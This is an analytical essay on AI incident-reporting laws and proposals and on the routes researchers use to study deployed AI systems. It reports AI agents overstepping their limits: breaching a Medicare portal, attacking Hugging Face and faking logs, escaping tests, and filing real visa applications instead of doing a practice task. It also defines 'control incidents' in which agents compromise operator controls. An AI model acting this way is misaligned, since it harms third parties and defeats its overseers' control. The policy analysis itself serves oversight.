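Foreign governments can also learn of incidents late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Even if California's and New York's laws had covered the breach, they wouldn't have helped much, because they require a report to the state, not to the organisation whose system the agent entered.

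In October, Anthropic disclosed a less serious accident. One of its models was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The case probably meets none of the state definitions, because it caused no injury and the model doesn't appear to have deceived Anthropic.

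The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process. The statement is not a statute, and it has no published deadline in hours or penalty comparable to New York's. Developers that depend on government contracts or goodwill may still comply.

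In the same month, NIST and two security agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The practices define a "control incident" as an agent compromising its operator's controls by taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, even if this affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The practices exclude actions caused mainly by an attacker, for example through prompt injection.

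The Hugging Face attack fits this definition, and Hoefer considers the visa applications very similar to what it describes. The definition would also answer the California office's concern about receiving reports of every cyberattack on an AI company. A state could require reports of control incidents, which originate with the AI system, without requiring reports of phishing emails and other ordinary cyberattacks that target the company's computers.

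Under the practices, developers should preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting a system. Developers can share information about incidents and near misses with the three agencies. The practices are less useful to an insurer, because they concern training and evaluation rather than a product already in use.

State law could make some federal guidance binding. California and New York may each designate a federal law or guidance document with reporting standards at least as strict as their own. A developer that chose to follow the federal standards instead would then violate state law if it failed to meet them. The October practices might qualify if the agencies added firm reporting deadlines. New York would still receive copies of reports sent to federal authorities, but SB 53 doesn't require copies, so California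 might lose information it would otherwise have received.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, proposes seven changes to state and EU rules. The recommendations mainly concern frontier developers, not deployers. GovAI is a research organisation unconnected to the GovAI Coalition of local governments.

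#### Near misses and internal use

GovAI wants mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. California's and New York's definitions already allow for internal incidents, so near misses would be the larger change in those states. With near-miss reporting, a state could learn that agents had escaped a test without having to wait for an injury or prove deception.

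The main risk is that regulators would receive too many reports. Suppose a developer's agents take 50 million actions a month in tests, and its controls block one in 100,000 for exceeding the agent's instructions. That makes 500 near misses a month. If an official spent two hours on each, one developer would occupy about six full-time staff. Developers could instead file individual reports only when an agent got past a control, and send monthly totals of blocked attempts and of all actions. The regulator could still detect a sudden rise in blocked attempts and ask for examples.

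*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents. It draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and discusses combining mandatory thresholds with voluntary reports. Voluntary reporting would help a deployer that noticed something worrying below the legal threshold, provided its contract didn't forbid the report.

#### Independent investigation

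GovAI recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. The Hugging Face case strongly supports this, since the company under investigation influenced which questions the investigators could ask. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had earlier proposed an independent agency to investigate AI incidents. A permanent agency would be better able than a hired auditor to resist a developer's limits on an investigation, but it would need technical staff and the legal power to demand records.

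That power would matter most for incidents involving customers. If an insurer's AI agent caused an incident, OpenAI could give an investigator the content log only if the law required it or the insurer agreed, because OpenAI must keep the insurer's data confidential. If the insurer held the only copy, the investigator would also need the power to demand records from deployers.

#### Tracing agents and preserving data

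Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but the public waited five more days to learn whose agent it was. GovAI therefore calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it. Agents could, for example, carry a digital identifier when they contact other systems. An escaped agent might not use it, so developers would also need records of every outside connection made during tests. For agents in normal use, the identifier should distinguish the deployer from the developer, so that a company with a complaint about an insurer's agent knows to contact the insurer.

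GovAI also wants rules on which data developers must preserve. Hoefer describes another accident, in which an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. If a customer's agent had sent such a tip and its logs expired after 30 days, the evidence would have been gone before anyone looked for it.

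Keeping every prompt for a year would solve that problem but create a large collection of private information. A better rule would preserve records of the agent's actions and outside connections for longer than the text it handled. The rule would have to cover deployers as well as developers, because a deployer using customer-held storage would have to keep these records itself. The faked logs in the Hugging Face case are also a reason to store the records where agents can't alter them.

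#### Legal protection for reporting

A candid report may reveal which safeguards failed and what engineers knew beforehand, and Hoefer points out that plaintiffs and prosecutors could use that information. California and New York exempt reports from public-records requests, but neither law expressly stops a court from ordering a developer to produce its own copy. The legal risk gives companies another reason to write vague reports.

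GovAI recommends piloting a safe harbour, meaning a legal promise not to penalise early, candid reports. An earlier proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggested protecting companies from liability for taking part in a reporting system. Aviation has similar protections.

The protection shouldn't stop a victim from claiming compensation. A law could bar lawyers from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. It could also withdraw the protection if the company first concealed the incident. For deployers, the safe harbour would have to cover claims by their vendors. Otherwise an insurer that reported an incident might avoid a state penalty but still be sued by its vendor for breach of confidentiality.

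#### Repairs and shared lessons

GovAI's final recommendation is that developers plan how to fix failures, regulators check that they do so, and other companies learn from the failures. New York's office may be able to do part of this without new legislation because, according to a PolicyRisk summary, it can make rules that require follow-up reports after an incident.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to privately exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement covers national-security and public-safety risks, but how the companies use it is unclear. An insurer would receive a warning through such an agreement only if its vendor passed one on. A regulator could publish which model version was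 affected and which safeguard failed, and leave out anything that would help someone repeat the attack.

### Carnegie's advice on SB 53

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out laws such as SB 53. The guide argues that the law should produce evidence for future policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the reasoning behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. The guide treats triage, or deciding which incident information needs attention first, as one of the choices that will determine how well the law works. It also urges California to ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents.

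Triage matters especially for deployers, because California's office may ignore reports from anyone but developers. The office could prioritize reports that include logs, or several reports about the same model version. If five insurers separately reported that the same agent was evading its controls, the pattern would deserve attention even if no single report proved an incident.

Better triage can't change which incidents developers must report. Governor Gavin Newsom's office defended SB 53 as a law "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The act requires yearly recommendations on how to define the models and developers it covers, but not on what counts as a critical safety incident. The state's emergency office has no express power to widen that last definition, so California would probably need to amend the law.

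### Extending the duty to deployers

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a memo responding to New York's law, argues that reporting should cover the whole supply chain. Matias and Zhang, who work with the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, would base the rules on how much freedom an agent has, which tools it can use and where it is deployed, because a threshold based on computing power doesn't measure any of these.

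Matias and Zhang's case is strongest for open-weight models. A developer can't monitor a model that somebody else runs privately, so a reporting duty on the developer alone will miss many failures. They cite research from the University of Toronto showing that publicly available models could power a self-spreading computer worm. The organisation running the model, or the victim of an attack, may be the only one able to report an incident.

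The same reasoning applies to a commercial model under zero data retention, since the deployer may have the only records. A duty to report would also largely solve the insurer's contract problem, because the law would then require the disclosure. A right to report wouldn't solve that problem unless the law also voided contract clauses that restrict reporting.

| Rule or proposal | Must deployers report? | May they report? | Would their contracts allow it? |
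|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | Yes, as members of the public | Usually for their own observations, but not for a vendor's confidential explanations |
| White House task force's demand | No, it is directed at developers | Depends on the process it sets up | The demand doesn't override contracts |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | No | Perhaps, though the practices concern training and evaluation | Contract limits still apply, because reports are voluntary |
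| GovAI's recommendations | No, they mainly concern developers | Through existing public routes | More easily, if the safe harbour covered vendors' claims |
| Carnegie's advice | No | Yes, and better triage could make officials more likely to read the report | No change |
| Citizens and Technology Lab's proposal | Yes, if a state made the wider duty mandatory | Yes | Generally, if the law required the report |

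If every company in the chain reported incidents, the insurer, the integrator, the cloud host and the developer might each report the same event, and a regulator could mistake it for four. A shared incident number would prevent this. The insurer could describe what happened and the developer could add the cause under that number, so neither would need to investigate the other's systems.

Matias and Zhang also warn that the RAISE Act gives some actors reasons to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports less burdensome to file, setting standards for them and documenting conflicts of interest. Their concern about conflicts applies to deployers as well as developers. An insurer might blame the model for an error that its employee should have caught, and a vendor might blame the insurer's instructions.

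### Security risks and the burden on companies

A detailed incident report could help someone repeat the attack. SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests partly because disclosure could threaten public safety or interfere with the response, but the exemption doesn't protect them from hackers. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would be safer than emailing them, although an intruder in the platform might find reports from several states at once.

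Regulators could reduce the danger by collecting less at first. Arnold and Llerena propose a simple notice when a full report would interfere with the response, followed by details once the company has contained the incident. Officials would also need the power to demand the developer's records, because a developer that controlled both the notice and the evidence could leave out embarrassing details.

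Companies also object to the cost. The reports states now require are too short to add much work, but near-miss counts, longer log storage and outside investigations would. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Arnold and Llerena would let developers report less urgent events periodically, so engineers could fix a problem before writing it up. They also warn against requiring disclosure of risk assessments without setting minimum standards for them, since a company could then report less by doing fewer assessments.

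The burden would be harder to justify for a small deployer. A medical practice with six employees can't trace an agent's actions through a cloud host and a developer's servers, but it could reasonably file a short notice with the time, the product and a description of the harm. The regulator could then require the larger companies to identify the model version and preserve their logs. The practice's contract should not let any of them penalise it for sending the notice.

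## How researchers get data on deployed AI

Companies report serious AI incidents to officials, who keep most of the details confidential. A researcher who wants to know how often AI systems give wrong answers in ordinary use needs another source of data.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, measured how much research addresses high-stakes risks in deployed AI systems. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers that five large AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025, and used a language model to help classify 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. They also searched the titles and abstracts of all 9,439 papers for words linked to these risks, such as "hospital", "misinformation" and "hallucinations". Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' matched.

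Strauss and colleagues blame a mismatch between access and incentives. Companies have detailed logs but little reason to publish findings that could lead to lawsuits or help competitors. University researchers have more reason to publish but can't see the logs. Strauss and colleagues also think that concern about existential risk has drawn companies towards studying models before release.

The paper counts support only part of this explanation. Universities published proportionally more on these risks than companies did, so a lack of access can't explain the companies' lower share. On accuracy, however, which includes hallucinations and coding errors, companies published 24 of their about 1,527 papers and universities 28 of their 3,578, so the companies' share was twice as high. The keyword search would also count a paper about hospitals that used only invented cases, and miss a study of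 real failures that used none of the keywords. The data researchers can obtain through each available route is better evidence of the access problem than the number of papers they publish.

### Studies that companies publish

Anthropic's Clio is the best-documented system for studying usage without having people read conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

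1. A model reads each conversation and answers a set question, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar answers together.
3. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
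5. Another check by a model removes any summary that still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from broad subjects such as writing down to narrow tasks.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose subjects they already knew. It assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so expense is no longer a good reason for a company not to study its logs.

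Clio is much better at finding common uses than rare errors. For its *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), Anthropic dropped groups of consumer requests with fewer than 500 conversations or 250 accounts. The same rule would remove the hypothetical insurers' 150 wrong answers a month, which come from only 50 customers. Even without the rule, Clio would probably group a wrong answer about water damage with correct ones, because they concern the same task.

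Clio's coverage of businesses has grown. The 2024 study excluded all business customers, including all API users. The 2025 report added a million API transcripts from customers who made up roughly half of Anthropic's direct API use. It classified 77% of the transcripts as automation, mostly customers handing Claude a whole task. Each transcript was a single prompt and answer, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, so a later correction might not appear.

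Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* uses conversations sampled every day instead of during one week, and again includes direct API traffic. Daily figures could help researchers link a change in behaviour to a particular update. But the report covers what people asked for and what Claude produced, not whether the answers were right. The API data also leaves out an insurer that uses Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud.

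Other companies' studies have similar gaps. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) analysed 105,000 conversations with Microsoft's workplace assistant, Copilot. Only totals could leave Microsoft's closed data environment, and each had to cover at least five users from five customers. The study excluded schools and data that Microsoft must keep within the EU, so it could reveal little about a European insurer. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) tracks messages, active users and the amount of text generated each week at organisations with ChatGPT Enterprise. A fall in use after an update could mean that employees had stopped trusting the product or that they were on holiday.

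The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40, from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall may reflect changes to the index, which added companies and questions about usage data and monitoring. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their main models. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The index measures only disclosure, so a company that publishes poor results could still score well.

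### Letting outsiders choose the questions

In 2026 Anthropic let outsiders use Clio, which it had renamed Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and the nonprofit METR. Each group wrote questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations involved tasks that affected other people or were hard to undo. Errors in such conversations can do harm, but the study didn't measure how often they occurred.

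The research groups could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, which could review their work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people misuse Claude. But according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the company chose groups it already knew, paid for the analysis and made the final decision about what data to share. It also removed or edited clusters covering 3% to 4% of the conversations in each study, mainly where they described how users got around its safeguards. This precaution is sensible, but it hides some of the failures that safety researchers most want to study.

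The outside researchers couldn't see the conversations, so they couldn't check whether a model had classified them correctly. The groups practised on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic dropped one of Oxford's questions because its wording had probably misled the model. Anthropic also warns that a model asked to find a problem in every conversation will find one, even if it is trivial.

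When failures are rare, classification errors can easily outnumber them, even at a low error rate. At the invented insurers' new failure rate of 7.5 per 100,000, a sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 19 bad answers. In Anthropic's original tests, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit the description of their group. If a search for bad answers had a similar error rate, it would misclassify about 7,500 of the 250,000 conversations.

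The pilot included no Team, Enterprise or API customers, so it couldn't cover the insurers. Anthropic found the process slow and labour-intensive and hasn't decided how far to expand it.

### Conversations that users donate

Researchers can bypass the company by getting chat histories directly from users. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export theirs. A program on each participant's computer removed names and contact details before the upload. The researchers received 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, and each participant's age and gender.

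Because they had the text, they could break down categories that companies report only as totals. For example, they found many Urdu-English translations in Pakistan and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, which OpenAI's standard categories don't separate out. Researchers could use the same method to study errors by asking donors which answers had turned out to be wrong.

The participants weren't typical of their countries. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited them through a website for paid online tasks, and two-thirds were men. People may also withhold their most sensitive conversations, which could include those where a wrong answer did the most damage. An insurer's employee can't simply donate the company's chats, because they contain policyholders' details and the employer controls the account. Donation therefore works much better for consumer chatbots than for AI that companies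 use in their own work.

### Incident databases and individual reports

Anyone can search the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from the public and covers harm and near harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which searches news stories. The monitor calls an event an incident only if harm occurred, and a hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm. Sidhu and colleagues point out that such differences make databases hard to compare. It is also unclear whether a recurring fault counts as one incident or many. The insurers' 150 wrong answers could be recorded as one entry or as 150, but most likely they would not be recorded at all, because no journalist had heard of them.

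These databases show what kinds of harm can happen, but they can't provide a failure rate. Many entries also concern how someone used a system rather than how well it worked. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* gives the example of New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software, which would be an incident even if the software never misidentified anyone.

The same paper proposes collecting many reports about one system and acting on the patterns in them. The company that runs the system, an organisation that uses it or an independent body could collect the reports. In one project, a hospital system gathered staff comments about an AI tool that writes notes during appointments. In the paper's example, such reports could reveal a pattern of errors about medicines that patients must take on a schedule. The hospital could then warn its doctors and tell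 the developer what to fix.

Informal reports have already exposed a serious fault. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users posted examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. But faults spread on social media mainly when they are funny or shocking and affect many people, so a mistake about basements in flood insurance policies would attract little attention.

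Even a well-run reporting scheme has to allow for some groups reporting problems more often than others. Suppose 20% of policyholders have basements, and 70 of 200 reports come from them. If all policyholders were equally likely to report a problem, the expected number would be 40, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 5.7, so 70 would be more than five standard deviations above it. But if basement owners are twice as likely to report, they should account for a third of the reports, or about 67, and 70 would not be unusual. The scheme's operator would need to check a random sample of claims before concluding that the assistant was at fault.

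### Working with a deployer

A researcher who works with a deployer can compare an AI system's output with what happened. The best-known example involves an older kind of AI, a statistical model that the health-records company Epic sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it, although little independent evidence of its accuracy was public.

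In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They compared its scores with the records of 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays.

At the alert threshold the hospital had chosen, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, and the patient developed sepsis in only 12% of them. The researchers also found that the model gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without sepsis 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic's own documents had reported 76% to 83%.

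Epic objected that the researchers hadn't allowed for the adjustments a hospital should make before using the model. That was fair criticism of the threshold, but changing the threshold doesn't change the 63% figure. In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of sepsis and begun advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

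The researchers' own hospital had the scores and the diagnoses, so they didn't need Epic's code or its records from other hospitals. A university could do the same with an insurer by matching the assistant's answers to claims files. The insurer's contract with its vendor might still limit this, since some vendors restrict outside testing or the release of results.

Researchers can rely on one partner only if failures are common. The Michigan hospital had 1,709 missed cases in less than a year, but a single insurer in the invented example would have about 24 bad answers. Researchers would need many insurers to take part, and insurers whose systems performed badly might refuse.

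| Route | What researchers get | Who controls it | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company studies | Common tasks and patterns of use | The company | Whether answers were right |
| Outside questions on company data | Totals that answer the researchers' questions | The company | The conversations themselves, and business customers |
| Donated conversations | Full text and donors' own accounts | Users | Most business use |
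| Incident databases | Descriptions of harmful events | Database editors | Failure rates, and harm that nobody publicised |
| Individual reports | Patterns in complaints about one system | Whoever runs the scheme | People who don't notice or report a problem |
| Work with a deployer | Answers matched to outcomes | The deployer | Other deployers' failures |

### Privacy where there is no trade secret

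The vendor may have to refuse a researcher's request for the exchange about water damage even if the exchange contains none of the vendor's trade secrets. The vendor promised the insurer to keep prompts and answers confidential, and the policyholder who wrote the letter never agreed to take part in research. Removing the policyholder's name may not hide their identity if the letter describes a burst pipe that the local newspaper covered.

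Consumer chats are often just as sensitive. In the survey behind *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 47% of respondents had asked ChatGPT for health advice and 35% had discussed their finances with it. Respondents considered sharing chats much less appropriate when nobody had told users about the data collection. Researchers who ask permission first will therefore meet less resistance, although the people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

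Publishing only totals protects people better, but readers can sometimes work out a missing figure by subtraction, as they could with the overlapping totals for the insurers. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might extract private information from summaries like Clio's.

Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the pilot's results. In two weeks they identified no users, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in each group, which will protect users better but make rare failures harder to find.

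A secure room, where researchers can read records but take away only approved totals, would let them check whether each answer was wrong instead of relying on a model's classification. But the developer's room would contain the exchange and the insurer's would contain the claims file, so someone would still have to combine them. The vendor would also need the insurer's permission to let anyone in, unless a law overrode the contract.

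Vetting researchers reduces the chance that they will misuse the data, but even vetted researchers can't study exchanges that the vendor deleted after 30 days or never stored.

### The EU's right of access to platform data

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, eligible researchers can collect data that is already public on a service, and vetted researchers can also request internal data.

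To get internal data, a researcher applies to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, protect the data and publish the results free of charge. The researcher must also need the data to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to public health, elections or children, or to assess a company's measures against them.

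If the coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base approves, it sends the company a formal request. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, particularly trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it must suggest another way to meet the request. The coordinator decides and can require researchers to use a secure room. Unlike in a voluntary pilot, the company can't choose the researchers or turn down a study it dislikes.

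The European Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2025. Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms* counted nineteen large platforms among those affected at the time. Access for vetted researchers began that October. The rules' preamble lists results from companies' tests of new features among the data researchers might request, and similar records would be valuable for studying an AI update.

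Researchers had already struggled to get public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms banned eligible researchers from scraping public data. The fine shows that a legal right can override a company's terms of use, but it came more than two years after the duty began to apply to X.

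The DSA has started to cover AI products. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, draw readers away from news sites. Google's search engine was already subject to the act, so AlgorithmWatch didn't have to wait for a new decision about AI.

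It was less clear whether chatbots counted as search engines, because the act defines a search engine as a service that searches, in principle, all websites. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that a service can qualify even if it writes an answer instead of listing links. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. According to Schumacher's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (2026), it was the first AI chatbot to come under these rules.

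The additional duties apply by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), so researchers couldn't yet use Article 40 to demand ChatGPT data in December 2026. They may later disagree with OpenAI about how much of ChatGPT Article 40 covers. ChatGPT's search feature has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, but many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If regulators accept this, researchers would have a much stronger case for requesting data on ordinary chats.

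Researchers will probably learn less from the right to public data on a chatbot than on a social network, because most chats are private. Vetted access could be more useful. A researcher might ask how often ChatGPT's search answers on medicines drew complaints, since public health is on the act's list of risks. The act would almost certainly not cover the insurers' claims assistant, because it is neither a search engine nor a public platform.

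### Proposals for access to logs

Strauss and colleagues propose a similar right for high-risk AI systems. Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies would provide records of events, traces of what the system did, and details of the model version and its known limitations. Researchers could then link a rise in errors to a particular version.

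The event records would use differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures so that nobody can tell whether any single record was in the data. For a simple count, the noise typically has a standard deviation of √2 / ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, that is about 14. The fifty insurers' monthly failures have a standard deviation of about 10 before noise is added, so the published figure would have one of √(10² + 14²), or about 17. The increase from 100 to 150 would be about 2.9 standard deviations instead of 5, which is still noticeable. A single insurer's increase from 2 to 3 would be undetectable. Hiding an insurer's whole contribution, rather than a single exchange, would take more noise.

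Companies object that sharing logs could expose them to lawsuits, help competitors and violate customers' privacy. Strauss and colleagues suggest protecting companies from some liability in return for access. They compare this with the reports of suspicious transactions that banks must file, for which the law protects banks from lawsuits. But those reports are strictly confidential, so the comparison fits reporting to regulators better than public research.

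The work of giving researchers access is a more serious objection than Strauss and colleagues allow. Anthropic's pilot suggests that the work is substantial, since it took a lot of staff time to serve three groups that never saw a conversation. Strauss and colleagues expect little extra work because companies already collect the data in standard formats. That may make logs easy to export, but checking them for private information still takes effort. Newer storage arrangements also leave many business conversations with the customer, so a law that covered only developers would miss them.

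### Safe harbours for researchers

Researchers can also create their own data by testing a system directly. This doesn't expose other people's conversations, but it may break the vendor's terms, which often ban attempts to bypass safeguards. The vendor could suspend the researcher's account or, in theory, sue.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that AI companies make two promises to researchers. Companies would promise not to take legal action against researchers who tested in good faith and followed rules for disclosing what they found. They would also promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts, because a suspension could interrupt a study even if the researcher was safe from a lawsuit. For this second promise, companies could let an independent body decide who qualified.

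Companies mainly object to researcher access because they can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker, since both may send the same forbidden request. Approving researchers in advance would help, but a company that did the approving itself could exclude its critics, which is a good reason to give the job to a university or another independent body.

A safe harbour makes it easier to find out whether a system can fail, but not how often it fails for real users. It also helps only with products that a researcher can use. A researcher can open a ChatGPT account but can't test an insurer's internal claims assistant unless the insurer provides access.
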